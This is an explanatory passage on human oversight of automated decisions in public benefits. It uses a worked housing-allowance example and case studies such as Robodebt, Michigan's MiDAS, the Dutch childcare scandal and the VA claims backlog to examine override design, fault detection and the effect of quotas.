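The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), which dealt with one of those requests, sets out the Home Office's position. The department said that it has no targets for acceptance or rejection and encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate. An accepted recommendation takes effect only when an official enters the action in a separate casework system. The department also said that a person reviews every recommendation where a decision would affect a migrant.

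The ICO accepted this account in a November 2024 notice, before Privacy International's complaint. However, it was deciding whether the Home Office could keep parts of the documents secret, and did not rule on whether the review was meaningful. The two accounts are also compatible, because a manual can encourage officials to reject bad recommendations while the form makes rejection take longer. Officials who accept a recommendation also have to enter the action in a separate casework system, but this does not require them to reconsider it.

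The Home Office and Privacy International disagree more directly about what the tool affects. The Home Office said that IPIC only recommends which cases to take forward and is not used for applications to enter or stay in the UK, removal directions or bail decisions. Privacy International points to training materials that mention recommendations on EU Settlement Scheme cases, bail conditions and returns. Part of this dispute may come from the difference between deciding a case and choosing it for action, which will seem small to someone whose case is prioritised for removal.

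When an official accepts a recommendation without giving reasons, someone who later challenges the decision cannot tell from the file whether the official considered the case. In a statement published by Privacy International, representatives of affected people said that officials sometimes accept recommendations this way.

#### Making agreement and disagreement equally easy

Requiring equal effort to agree or override need not take more time overall. Suppose the fictitious agency requires a ten-minute justification for each override and none for agreement. If caseworkers override exactly the 600 wrong denials, they spend 100 hours a month on justifications. The agency could instead require a two-minute note on each of the 3,000 recommended denials, whatever the caseworker decides, which would also take 100 hours a month.

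| | Reasons for overrides only | Short reasons for every recommended denial |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time to accept a denial | 0 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Extra time to override a denial | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total if caseworkers override all 600 wrong denials | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Total if caseworkers accept every denial | 0 hours | 100 hours |

The last row shows that when only overrides need reasons, the caseworkers can save 100 hours by checking nothing. If accepting and overriding require equal notes, accepting everything saves no writing time, though it still saves reading time.

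An agency that wants to discourage bad overrides would do better to ask caseworkers what their overrides are based on than to make overriding harder. Most of the bail judges and Swedish caseworkers whose decisions researchers compared with an algorithm's would have done better to override less, or to choose different cases, and making overrides harder might stop some careless ones. But a ten-minute form deters the busiest people most, and a caseworker who is sure of a small correction may give up sooner than a colleague with a strong prejudice.

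Swedish caseworkers' overrides succeeded when they rested on a concrete new fact, such as a job about to start, which suggests a way to divide authority. A caseworker could override a recommendation alone when a document or a clear rule settles the matter, such as a payslip that corrects a wage record. When she relies on a prediction or her impression of the applicant, she could ask a colleague for a second opinion. She would also need a second opinion before accepting a recommendation based on a prediction, so that accepting takes as much effort as overriding. The Swedish figures come from predictions about employment, and nobody has shown that this division works in a benefits office.

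The official procedure assigned one caseworker and one supervisor to each report, but the hotline staff worked in an open office and already discussed puzzling scores with each other. Kawakami and colleagues recommend that agencies support these conversations and give staff better information about the tool, because otherwise staff may pass on mistaken theories about it.

An agency could also forbid overrides to make decisions uniform. Staff could then correct a wrong result only by changing what they enter. The category of an allegation is one of the few entries through which Allegheny's hotline caseworkers can influence a score, and one staff member described holding back on it when it might raise the score unfairly. A ban on overrides would probably encourage this. Staff would still exercise discretion, but they would do so in data entry, where a supervisor or hearing officer is less likely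 to see it.

The written record can be short, but for each recommended denial it needs to include the caseworker's first view, the recommendation, the final decision, the deciding fact and the document that proves that fact. Caseworkers can save time by choosing from a list of standard reasons, with a free text box for cases that do not fit. The list should not include "Agree with system", because that does not identify a fact. The agency can also copy the deciding fact into the notice, so that the mother would read "we deducted €0 for childcare" instead of "income exceeds the limit".

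### Rationing departures from the rules

Some agencies limit how often staff may depart from a rule, and the Allegheny staff behaved as though an unstated limit existed. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, calculate how a caseworker would use a fixed number of overrides. In their model, which comes from services for homeless people, one place is available in each period and two households need it. The standing rule gives the place to the worse-off household, but the caseworker may use an override to give it to the other household if it would benefit more.

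She should use an override only if the extra benefit today is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later:

*threshold = expected future welfare with all remaining overrides − expected future welfare with one fewer.*

Suppose a caseworker has two decisions and one override left. Half the time, the rule already picks the household that would benefit more, so an override gains nothing. The other half of the time, an override gains 10 points of welfare on average. Saving the override for the final decision is therefore worth half of 10, or 5 points, so she should use it now only if it would gain at least 5. If she still has it at the final decision, she should use it for any gain.

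Pokharel and colleagues prove that the size of the gains does not affect how often the ideal caseworker overrides, because if every gain is a thousand times larger, so is the threshold. How often she overrides depends instead on how the gains are distributed. If most overrides achieve little but a few prevent a disaster, she should wait for those few. If the gains are all fairly similar, she has little reason to wait and uses her overrides early.

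Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers assign households to emergency shelter or to scarcer transitional housing. They had to infer the standing rule from the data, so an "override" here means a departure from the inferred rule. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had recently moved out and freed places. They also departed from the rule more often on Mondays and early in the financial year. This fits a model in which people use up a limited stock early, but staffing and intake schedules could produce the same pattern. The researchers treat the calendar results as descriptive.

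The model is useful for understanding caseworkers who allocate scarce places, where an override takes a place from one household and gives it to another. It would be a poor guide to the housing allowance. Everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to the money, so correcting one wrong denial takes nothing from another applicant. If the agency allowed 300 overrides a month, its caseworkers could correct at most half of the 600 wrong denials. An applicant wrongly denied on the 28th might lose her allowance because corrections for other people had already used up the month's overrides.

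An informal limit on overrides can have the same effect. A caseworker who expects trouble after too many overrides will save them for the most shocking cases and let smaller errors through. The agency does have to ration review time, however, because a long review of one file leaves less time for the others.

### One recommended denial at the agency

If a caseworker divides her day equally among 20 files, she spends most of it on recommended approvals. Recommended denials are more than twice as likely to be wrong, so extra time spent on them is more likely to catch an error. The agency might divide the day as follows.

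| Files | Number a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recommended approvals | 10 | 8 | 80 |
| Other recommended approvals | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Recommended denials, standard review | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| Recommended denials, long review | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| Total | 20 | 18 on average | 360 |

Of the four approvals in the second row, three would be files with a warning sign, such as records that do not match, and one would be picked at random. The recommendation is hidden, as it is for the six denials, so the caseworker cannot tell whether it was to approve or deny. The random file gives the agency some idea of what it misses in routine files.

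The caseworker first reviews each of the six denials for 20 minutes. A file moves to a long review if her view differs from the recommendation, if a missing fact could reverse the result, or if she cannot interpret a document in that time. The last condition helps applicants with foreign bank statements, because caseworkers might otherwise miss errors in their cases more often. It may also make those applicants wait longer, so the agency should track the delay as well as the error rate.

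The mother's file contains a payslip and her form, which mentions a childminder, but she forgot to attach a receipt. The review of her case might go like this.

| Step | What the caseworker does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | Reads the form and payslip, and notes "probably eligible at €1,850, childminder receipt missing" | 10 |
| Comparison | Opens the recommendation to deny and sees a childcare deduction of €0 | 3 |
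| Original documents | Confirms that the payslip and tax record both show €2,150 | 7 |
| Rule | Reads the regulation and finds that it covers childminders | 10 |
| Applicant | Telephones the mother, asks for the receipt and checks it when it arrives | 20 |
| Decision and record | Approves the allowance, records the €300 and the receipt, and reports the nursery rule to the software team | 10 |

The first three steps are the standard review. The file gets the other 40 minutes because the caseworker finishes those steps with a disagreement she can state. She does not need a supervisor's approval, because a regulation and a receipt are enough to decide the matter. If the receipt showed only €100 a month, the mother's countable income would be €2,050 and the denial would stand. The caseworker would write the same kind of note, and the notice to the mother would state which amount the agency had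 used.

A caseworker will have four files that need a long review on some days and none on others. If each caseworker had her own allowance of two long reviews a day, she would face the same choice as the caseworker in Pokharel and colleagues' model and might save one for a worse case. The agency can avoid this by pooling the reviews. Its 25 caseworkers can do 50 long reviews a day, and the software produces about 30 wrong denials a day, which leaves room for 20 files that the software got right. Fifty reviews are enough only if the standard review picks out the right files. If a caseworker skims the form in the first ten minutes and misses the word "childminder", she will agree with the software, and the mother's file will not get a long review.

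This arrangement leaves caseworkers less time to check routine approvals. If the warning signs were no better than chance, about 430 of the 5,000 routine approvals each month would be wrong, and a caseworker would have eight minutes to catch each error. An agency that considered wrong approvals as serious as wrong denials might lengthen the routine reviews to 10 minutes and cut the long reviews to 50.

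## How can staff detect a fault that runs through many cases?

Suppose the caseworker who found the childminder's fees had corrected the mother's file without reporting the nursery rule to the software team. The program would still not count childminders' fees. Say this affects 1 percent of applications, or 100 a month, all from eligible parents whom the software recommends denying. These 100 cases are among its 600 wrong denials.

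Each caseworker therefore sees about four such files a month, among roughly 400. By chance, two of the 25 caseworkers would see at most one, and another would see eight or more. If caseworkers catch half of all wrong denials, each corrects about two childminder cases a month, probably a week or two apart and among some 15 other overrides. She may reasonably attribute one to a badly completed form and the other to a data entry error. The 50 parents whose files nobody corrects lose the allowance, and the same happens the next month.

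More careful reading would help some of these parents, but it might not expose the fault. A caseworker can decide every file correctly without learning that the errors share a cause. Allegheny's hotline staff often resisted wrong scores but, it seems, did not discover the software fault that caused them.

### Putting the overrides together

Together, the 25 caseworkers correct about 50 childminder cases a month, or two or three every working day. The agency can spot this pattern if caseworkers give each override a code for the fact that decided it. Suppose the code "childcare deduction missing" normally appears five times a month. In the first week after a faulty software update, it would appear about 12 times, even though caseworkers would have corrected an average of only one case for every two of them.

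The codes have to be specific. If the only choice is "income incorrect", which might normally cover 150 overrides a month, the childminder cases raise the count to about 200, which could be mistaken for a busy month. But codes only cover problems that somebody anticipated. Staff can catch others with a shared fault log, where any caseworker can describe something odd and colleagues can add their own examples. The log can also include cases where the caseworker agreed with the recommendation, such as when it was right for a strange reason.

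A log depends on people writing in it. Staff in Allegheny stopped sending comments about the tool when the replies mostly defended the score. At the housing allowance agency, each entry could show who is looking into it and what they have found, which gives other caseworkers a reason to add their own.

Complaints belong in the same log. In the Dutch city that uses the Avola rule engine, nobody tracked error metrics, according to an official impact assessment that de Troya and colleagues found. When asked about errors, the city had answered that the number was too marginal to state. The software's supplier received incident reports, but a workshop participant could not tell whether these described citizens' cases or were only technical logs. De Troya and colleagues infer that the city may handle complaints one at a time without analysing them together, in which case nobody would ask the supplier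 to correct a recurring error. They identified this as a risk but did not find a fault that the city had missed.

### Faults that nobody overrides

If the caseworkers also believe that only nursery fees count, they will not override these denials, so neither the codes nor the log will show the problem. The agency then needs checks that do not depend on anyone noticing a mistake.

One way to detect a fault that runs through many cases is to compare recommendations across groups of applicants and across software versions. Suppose 500 applicants a month pay a nursery and another 500 pay a childminder.

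| Recommended denials a month | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who pay a nursery (500) | 150 | 150 |
| Applicants who pay a childminder (500) | 150 | 250 |
| All applicants (10,000) | 2,900 | 3,000 |

The overall denial rate rises only from 29 to 30 percent, which is unlikely to attract notice, but the rate among parents who pay a childminder rises from 30 to 50 percent. Comparing offices can also reveal a fault. If one office records 20 childminder overrides and a similar office records none, staff at the second may be missing faulty recommendations.

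As with any gap in denial rates, the cause may be a difference in incomes. The comparison also requires the agency to record the type of childcare in a form it can count, and to think of comparing these two groups. If the software has had the fault from the start, staff have no earlier version to compare it with.

The agency can also have caseworkers decide a random set of files from the original documents, without seeing the software's recommendations. Afterwards, someone compares the caseworkers' decisions with those recommendations and looks for disagreements with the same cause. This is a stricter check than asking for the caseworker's view before showing the recommendation, because the software cannot influence the decision at any stage.

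Checking a random sample of files is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. A sample of 200 would contain, on average, only two files affected by the childminder fault, and about one sample in seven would contain none. The agency would need 1,000 files to expect ten. At six extra minutes per file, that would take 100 hours a month, or 3 percent of the caseworkers' time. Even then, the check would miss a fault if the programmer and the caseworkers had learned the same wrong rule from the same manual. To find it, someone would have to compare the manual with the regulation.

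### When staff work around the fault

Caseworkers who notice a fault may also find it quicker to work around it than to report it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) is a two-year study of a private agency that provides child welfare services under contract to the state of Wisconsin. It draws on observations of 80 team meetings and interviews with 20 staff.

The agency had to use an algorithm based on a questionnaire called Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths, or CANS. The questionnaire's 104 items were meant to help professionals discuss a child's needs. The algorithm used the answers to recommend mental health services and to set the level of foster care and the foster parents' pay. If a child's behaviour improved, the pay fell at the next six-monthly assessment.

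Staff changed the answers to get workable results. One consultant described a child who became severely depressed every holiday season, so a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. The algorithm covered only the past 30 days, so staff edited the scores in advance. Other staff exaggerated a child's needs because the standard rate was too low to keep a good foster home. When the algorithm recommended a residential centre that had no room, staff altered the scores to fit a placement that did. Experienced caseworkers taught new ones how to do this without drawing attention.

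Saxena and Guha call this *repair work*, the extra labour people do to keep a process going when a tool disrupts it. Many of these edits probably helped the child concerned, but together they made the data a poor guide to what children needed. Some children went to therapy they did not need, and payments in some cases kept rising, although policymakers had expected better care to reduce costs. Repair work can also defeat the checks described above, because if staff adjust the input until the recommendation suits the case, the records show that they agreed with the tool.

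The same would happen at the housing allowance agency if a caseworker entered the childminder as a "registered nursery". The mother would get her allowance within a minute and the nursery rule would appear in the file to have worked, but the caseworker would have put a false entry in an official record. An agency that wants to learn about workarounds has to let staff report them without punishment, perhaps with a code for "changed an entry to get the right result", and then fix the tool so that staff no longer need them.

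Different staff at the Wisconsin agency noticed different faults. A clinical therapist knew that children often behave worse when they start therapy, which the algorithm could wrongly count as a failure of care. Caseworkers had not heard of this problem and were more concerned that the algorithm did not account for past trauma. A case manager had about 20 cases, while the consultants who helped find children permanent homes each advised on about 150 and so had a better chance of seeing a pattern. The agency could not easily look for patterns itself because it could not download its cases from the state's data system. Only two of the 20 people interviewed were case managers, and the study does not count how often staff edited scores, so it shows how workarounds hide faults but not how common the workarounds are.

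### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared claimants' statements with employers' records and could issue a finding of fraud without an employee reviewing the case. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the weeks. A woman who worked in January and February and lost her job in March could therefore appear to have earned wages while she claimed benefits. The system sent questions to claimants, often through online accounts they no longer used, and treated a missing answer as evidence of fraud. Penalties could reach four times the disputed amount. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite the Michigan case in their list of the harms of benefits algorithms, which include ruined credit.

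The agency later reviewed its fraud findings and found that about 85 percent of some 40,000 fully automated ones were wrong, as were 44 percent of some 22,600 that involved a person. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap does not measure the effect of human review. Still, 44 percent is a very high error rate for findings that involved a person.

Override codes and a fault log would have recorded little, because no employee worked on most of the cases. A random check would have revealed the fault very quickly, since about 42 of any 50 automated findings would have been wrong. Instead, claimants and their lawyers drew attention to the fault. A claimant who won her case got her own finding cancelled, but this did not change the program. In 2015 lawyers combined the complaints in a federal lawsuit, and the agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings that year.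 A 2017 settlement committed it to the wider review.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks the parents' costs later. For years, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs had to repay the whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. The authority also selected applications for checking with a risk model that took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality discriminatory.

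Staff did not learn why the risk model had selected the files they checked. They could see a family with a missing receipt or an unpaid contribution, and the demand for repayment was correct under the rule as they had learned it. Cases decided without a recommendation would not have exposed the all-or-nothing rule, because people and software applied the same harsh reading of the law. Comparing selection rates by nationality could have exposed the model's bias.

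Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, did see the wider problem. She wrote in a March 2017 memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and it became public only in 2020. The National Ombudsman also called for compensation in August 2017. The authority maintained that the law required full repayment, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019, so internal objections were easy to dismiss.

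The parents' lawyers, two members of parliament and journalists continued to pursue the matter. A parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used nearly the same arithmetic as Michigan's system. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A*, the Australian Public Service Commission's account of the official inquiries. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) reports that the Department of Human Services took a benefit recipient's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight.

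Suppose a man earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost his job, claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reported no income. Averaging his earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 in each, so he appears to have concealed A$13,000 while on benefits. The department demanded repayment from people who could not show that such a figure was wrong, and some had to account for income from as far back as 2010–11.

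Compliance officers could see this was wrong when the file contained evidence of what a person had actually earned. One of them, Colleen Taylor, wrote to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her as writing that staff "are being asked to ignore evidence that no debt exists". She retired in mid-2017 after her warnings went unheeded, according to The Canberra Times.

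Other staff gave similar accounts. Johnson (2023) reports anonymous submissions in which frontline workers said that they and their bosses had known the debts were illegal. The public service union CPSU says that staff who spoke out were ignored, silenced and even threatened. These accounts came after the scheme collapsed, and the union was defending its members. But SBS reports that an official inquiry into the conduct of public servants also found that employees had felt unable to raise risks because senior leaders were intimidating.

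The managers would probably have learned little from a fault log. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, which condenses the royal commission's findings on the scheme, describes an internal analysis from 2014, before the launch. Just over 95 percent of the debts that the department calculated by averaging differed from the amount it calculated by hand. The summary does not give the size of the differences, but they were a clear sign that the method was unreliable. In the same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that such debts might not be consistent with the law.

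A tribunal overturned several averaged debts in 2016 and 2017, and on 8 March 2017 it held that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence of a debt. The Department of Human Services did not appeal. Its appeals branch listed the rulings in one document, which reached the chief counsel, the department's most senior lawyer. She later accepted that she had failed to set up a system for monitoring the legal issues the rulings raised. The royal commission blamed a culture that did not allow officials to reflect on challenges to the scheme, and also described a strong drive for budget savings.

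External checks failed partly because officials withheld information. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017 and concluded that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found that Mark Withnell, of the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials preparing the proposal for ministers in 2015. It judged both cases to be serious corrupt conduct, on the balance of probabilities, and cleared the four other people it investigated. In 2017, PricewaterhouseCoopers consultants had almost finished a critical report on the scheme. The royal commission concluded that the head of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell, decided they should not deliver it.

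The government abandoned the method only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of it did not comply with the law. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* notes that the Federal Court also found the scheme unlawful late that year. According to The New Daily (2024), the scheme recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people, and the government agreed in 2020 to pay A$1.8 billion to settle a class action.

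### Who can stop the tool?

The Department of Human Services could suspend Robodebt, and did so in January 2017 to fix problems that recipients had experienced. It resumed the scheme after the Ombudsman's favourable report. But the people who could stop the scheme had also promised savings from it, and the staff who knew from their files that the debts were wrong had no power to suspend it.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban define human oversight as actual power to intervene, which includes modifying, suspending or ending a system's use. A caseworker who can override a recommendation has only a small part of that power. The housing allowance agency could give the rest to a named person who does not run the software and is not responsible for the savings it is supposed to produce, with a deputy to cover absences. The named person would need to read the fault log directly, because a manager who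 summarises it can leave out awkward entries.

She should be able to switch off only part of the tool when something looks wrong. For the childminder fault, she could suspend recommendations for the 1,000 applicants a month who have childcare costs and ask caseworkers to calculate those incomes by hand. At ten extra minutes a file, this would take 167 hours a month, or between 5 and 6 percent of the caseworkers' time. If she left the tool on for these applicants, about 50 eligible parents would lose their allowance each month.

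The agency can also decide in advance when she must act. If a code that normally appears five times a month is entered for ten overrides in a week, the agency could require her to suspend that part of the tool or explain in writing within two days why she has not. A written refusal would at least leave evidence for an auditor. The threshold would miss a fault that affects only a few people each month, so she should also be free to act on a single convincing report, such as one that quotes the regulation.

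She could still be wrong or give in to pressure, so outsiders need a way to find out. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended better channels for feedback from frontline staff and a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to senior officials' attention. It also asked the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions, and proposed a legal duty for agency heads to ensure their staff assist the Ombudsman. An outside auditor can find warnings that managers ignored by reading the fault log, but only if staff were not too afraid to record them.

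After the software team fixes the nursery rule, the agency still has to correct earlier decisions. It cannot wait for parents to complain, because their notices did not mention childcare. It would have to search for every denied application that lists a childminder and a deduction of €0, recalculate the income and pay what it owes.

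## What happens when caseworkers are judged by the number of cases they close?

The caseworker who found the childminder's fees spent an hour on the mother's file. In the agency's monthly report, that file counts as one closed case, the same as a file a colleague approved in eight minutes. A caseworker's throughput is the number of cases she completes in a given period. It is easy to measure because nobody has to judge whether her decisions were right.

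### The price of an override

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained the danger of such measures in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, and her employer can measure some of them better than others. Rewarding her for the tasks that are easier to measure makes her work harder on them, but if the tasks compete for her time, she puts less effort into the others. For example, teachers who are paid by test scores may spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

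In the simplest version of the argument, a caseworker has two tasks, closing files and careful checking, and finds an hour of either equally tiring. She receives a reward of *a* for each hour of closing files and *b* for each hour of checking. She will do both only if *a* = *b*. If *a* is larger, she will spend every hour closing files. An agency that cannot measure checking cannot reward it, so *b* is zero and even a small reward for closed files would end the checking. Real caseworkers respond less sharply because most of them want to get decisions right, which gives them a reason to check even without a reward from the agency. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer who cannot measure an important task may do best to offer weak rewards, or none, for the tasks it can measure. The employer can also put the two kinds of work into separate jobs.

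The housing allowance agency expects each caseworker to close 20 files a day, or 400 a month, at an average of 18 minutes each. Suppose that correcting a wrong denial takes 40 minutes more than accepting it, as it did in the mother's case. A caseworker could close 2.2 average files in that extra time. Wrong denials make up 6 percent of her files. The table shows how many files she closes if she corrects none, half or all of the wrong denials and spends 18 minutes on every other file.

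| Wrong denials she corrects | Files closed in a month | Wrong denials corrected | Wrong denials left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 0 | 24 |
| Half | 375 | 11 | 11 |
| All | 353 | 21 | 0 |

A manager who ranks caseworkers by the number of cases they close will put those who never correct the algorithm's recommendations at the top, because corrections take time. This ranking discourages overrides even if the manager doesn't intend it to or realize that it does.

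A quota can also discourage a caseworker from investigating a recommendation she isn't sure is wrong. After 20 minutes she may have only a suspicion, for example because the form mentions a childminder but the deduction is €0. If she investigates and the denial turns out to be right, she has closed two fewer files and corrected nothing. The agency can make time for some long reviews by shortening routine ones, but a caseworker who falls behind can still catch up by accepting the next denial without investigating it.

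### What people have to answer for

Experiments on automation suggest that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the right thing. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for the US space agency NASA, describes a simulated flight task that shows the errors that checking can prevent. Eighty students watched gauges and a map, and half of them also had a computer that told them when to act. The computer failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the computer missed an average of 2.4 of these six, while students without it missed 0.2. The computer also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them, although they knew that the gauges were always accurate. Overall, the students with the computer still did better, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84.

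Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants made fewer errors of this kind when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A quota instead holds a caseworker accountable for the number of cases she closes. The experiment is not evidence that this would also reduce errors, and Holmström and Milgrom's argument is a reason to expect that it would increase them.

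Accountability does not always work as a remedy. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-style flight scenarios to pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that imposing accountability did not significantly change their performance. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with a computer's help. Those whose computer was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose computer was right 80 percent of the time, but accountability removed the difference. Wilkins says in a thesis that there is surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation. None of these experiments involved benefit claims, where a caseworker has to answer for the same kind of decision for years.

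### The backlog of veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) decides whether veterans receive disability benefits for conditions linked to their military service. It counts a claim as part of its backlog if the claim is still undecided after 125 days. *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, an investigation by the US news outlet NOTUS, reports that the backlog fell from more than 400,000 claims in March 2024 to around 70,000 in 2026.

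Staff described heavy pressure to keep reducing the backlog. They must spend 80 percent of their working hours each year actively on cases, and anyone who misses this or the production target can be put on an improvement plan that may lead to dismissal. Employees complained that training, meetings with supervisors and even computer failures no longer excuse a shortfall. VA Secretary Doug Collins ended the department's union agreements in 2025, which allowed him to impose new conditions without negotiation while the matter is in court. The department also brought back mandatory overtime and increased automation. Management offered an extra day off and ten days of remote work if the backlog reached a record low. The backlog stopped just above the goal of 64,000 claims, and staff did not get the day off.

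Staff describe effects close to what Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts. The department raised the quota for attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which reviews denied claims. One attorney said that they now send a case back as soon as they find one mistake, without checking for others. The case counts towards the quota, and someone else has to deal with any other mistake. In a survey of the Board's attorneys, commissioned by a union chapter that represents them, about 97 percent said the new quotas made errors in decisions more likely, and 93 percent said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review.

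There is less evidence on the role of software. A lawyer for veterans told NOTUS that the workload gives some staff an incentive to click "approve" because the AI has indicated that a claim is good. This would be automation bias made worse by a quota. However, the lawyer was describing other people's work, and the article does not explain what the software recommends or how often staff disagree with it.

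The VA denied 35 percent of claims in the 2024 fiscal year, 38 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to internal figures. From October to December 2025, it completed nearly 30,000 more claims than in the same months two years earlier but granted 9,000 fewer. NOTUS treats this as support for the fear that staff deny claims to save time. It could be, but the denial rate would also rise if more of the new claims were weak. The mix of claims may well have changed, because a 2022 law made millions of veterans newly eligible due to exposure to toxic substances.

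Individual cases are better evidence that errors happen, but they don't show how common errors are. Paul Rushing, an army veteran who had a stroke at 54, received a denial letter that mentioned medical problems he did not have. He sent a note from a VA doctor linking more of his conditions to his service. The VA denied the claim again within days, and according to documents that NOTUS reviewed, the person who decided the claim had not assessed the new evidence.

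The VA replies that its accuracy has risen. Its published figures, based on a random sample, show that around 83 percent of claims are error-free, up from a low of about 79 percent in 2024. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs evaluations and audits for the department's inspector general, said the benefits office is so focused on production that "it's at the expense of quality". Her auditors look for any departure from law or policy and find more errors than the department, which uses a limited checklist.

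Both could be right, because Van Haeren's comparison concerns how many errors there are and the department's concerns whether they are becoming rarer. If the checklist has stayed the same, the trend in its results is evidence about the errors it covers, but staff under pressure might take care over those and neglect the rest. Complaints and accuracy could also rise together, because the number of wrong decisions can grow while the error rate falls. If the rate falls from 21 to 17 percent, a department that completes at least 24 percent more claims will make more mistakes than before.

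This evidence doesn't show that the quotas caused errors. Pending requests for a second review within the VA have doubled since President Trump took office in January 2025, but the VA has also made more decisions, so more people can ask for one. Lawyers mostly meet veterans whose claims went badly, so the cases they see may not be typical. Other things changed at the same time, including the loss of 2,400 claims processors, and no comparable office kept the old targets. The backlog also fell for more than one reason. Under President Biden the department had hired 7,300 more processors, and its inventory of claims fell by nearly half between early 2024 and Trump's inauguration.

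Several employees criticized the backlog figure because, they said, the clock for a case returns to zero when a veteran appeals a denial. A quick wrong denial would therefore shrink the backlog even though the veteran is still waiting.

### Fast teams in Texas

A study of Texas helps test whether fast work must be careless. James (2024), in *The Effect of Managers on Public Service Provision*, examined 30 million decisions on Medicaid health insurance, SNAP food assistance and TANF cash assistance between 2018 and 2023. Caseworkers each decide about 180 cases a month, in teams of around ten under a manager. Managers review caseworkers' output and errors, but pay hardly depends on either, and dismissals are rare.

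A computer gives each caseworker the next case in a statewide queue, so nobody can pick the easy ones, and James adjusted for the type of case. Caseworkers also change managers fairly often, mostly because other staff have left, so he could compare the same caseworker's work under different managers and separate the manager's influence from the caseworker's own habits. Differences between managers explained 8 to 10 percent of the variation in how many cases caseworkers decided, how many they approved and how often they wrongly denied someone.

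James estimated wrong denials with a *miss rate*, the share of all reviewed cases in which the caseworker denied the application, the household applied again within three months, and the second application succeeded. The miss rate averaged 6.5 percent. Applicants in Texas seldom appeal because reapplying is much quicker, so the miss rate includes errors that appeal figures would leave out.

The miss rate also leaves out people who give up after a wrong denial. It counts a correct denial as a miss if the applicant later lost a job or found a missing document and applied again. James repeated his analysis with the miss rate halved and doubled, and his main results held.

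The data do not show wrong approvals directly, since people who receive money by mistake have no reason to apply again. James inferred them. If two groups of caseworkers receive the same mix of cases, then

*difference in wrong approvals = difference in approval rate + difference in miss rate.*

Suppose one group approves 3 more cases in every 100 than another and initially denies 1 fewer eligible household. That household accounts for one of the extra approvals, so the other two must have gone to people who did not qualify.

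Among managers, throughput and accuracy were almost uncorrelated, whether James gave more weight to wrong denials or to wrong approvals. The fast teams included both accurate and inaccurate ones. He calculates that replacing the slowest tenth of managers with typical ones would let the state complete 2.1 percent more cases with no loss of accuracy.

Individual caseworkers showed a different pattern. The fastest approved about 3 percentage points more cases than the slowest, and their miss rate was about 1 point lower. By the formula above, their rate of wrong approvals was about 2 points higher. Whether they did their jobs better depends on how one weighs the two errors and on how many wrongly denied households reapply. If only half do, the fastest caseworkers' true rate of wrong denials was 2 points lower and their rate of wrong approvals only 1 point higher.

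Speed was associated with approval in Texas, but staff at the VA fear that it leads to denial. A likely reason is that hurried people make whichever decision takes less work, which differs between programmes. At the housing allowance agency, the quickest decision is to accept what the software has proposed.

The Texas results are evidence against the claim that closing many cases proves careless review, but they are weaker evidence about what a new quota would do. James compared managers who worked under the same rules. A manager can raise throughput by answering questions quickly or training people well without taking time from checking, but threatening slow staff with dismissal might reduce that time. The caseworkers in his data also had no software recommendations, so they couldn't save time in the quickest way, by accepting one.

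The miss rate also matters for workload, because a wrongly denied applicant may apply again. If the mother reapplies and a caseworker then corrects the software's mistake, the second review takes 58 minutes, which is the usual 18 plus 40 for the correction. Correcting the mistake in the first review would have added only the 40. Careful first reviews therefore save staff time if more than about seven in ten wrongly denied applicants return. If fewer return, the agency saves time by making the mistake, and the families who give up go without benefits. A count of closed files doesn't show the repeated work, since it records the mother's two applications as two completed cases.

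### Assigning cases and suggesting dates

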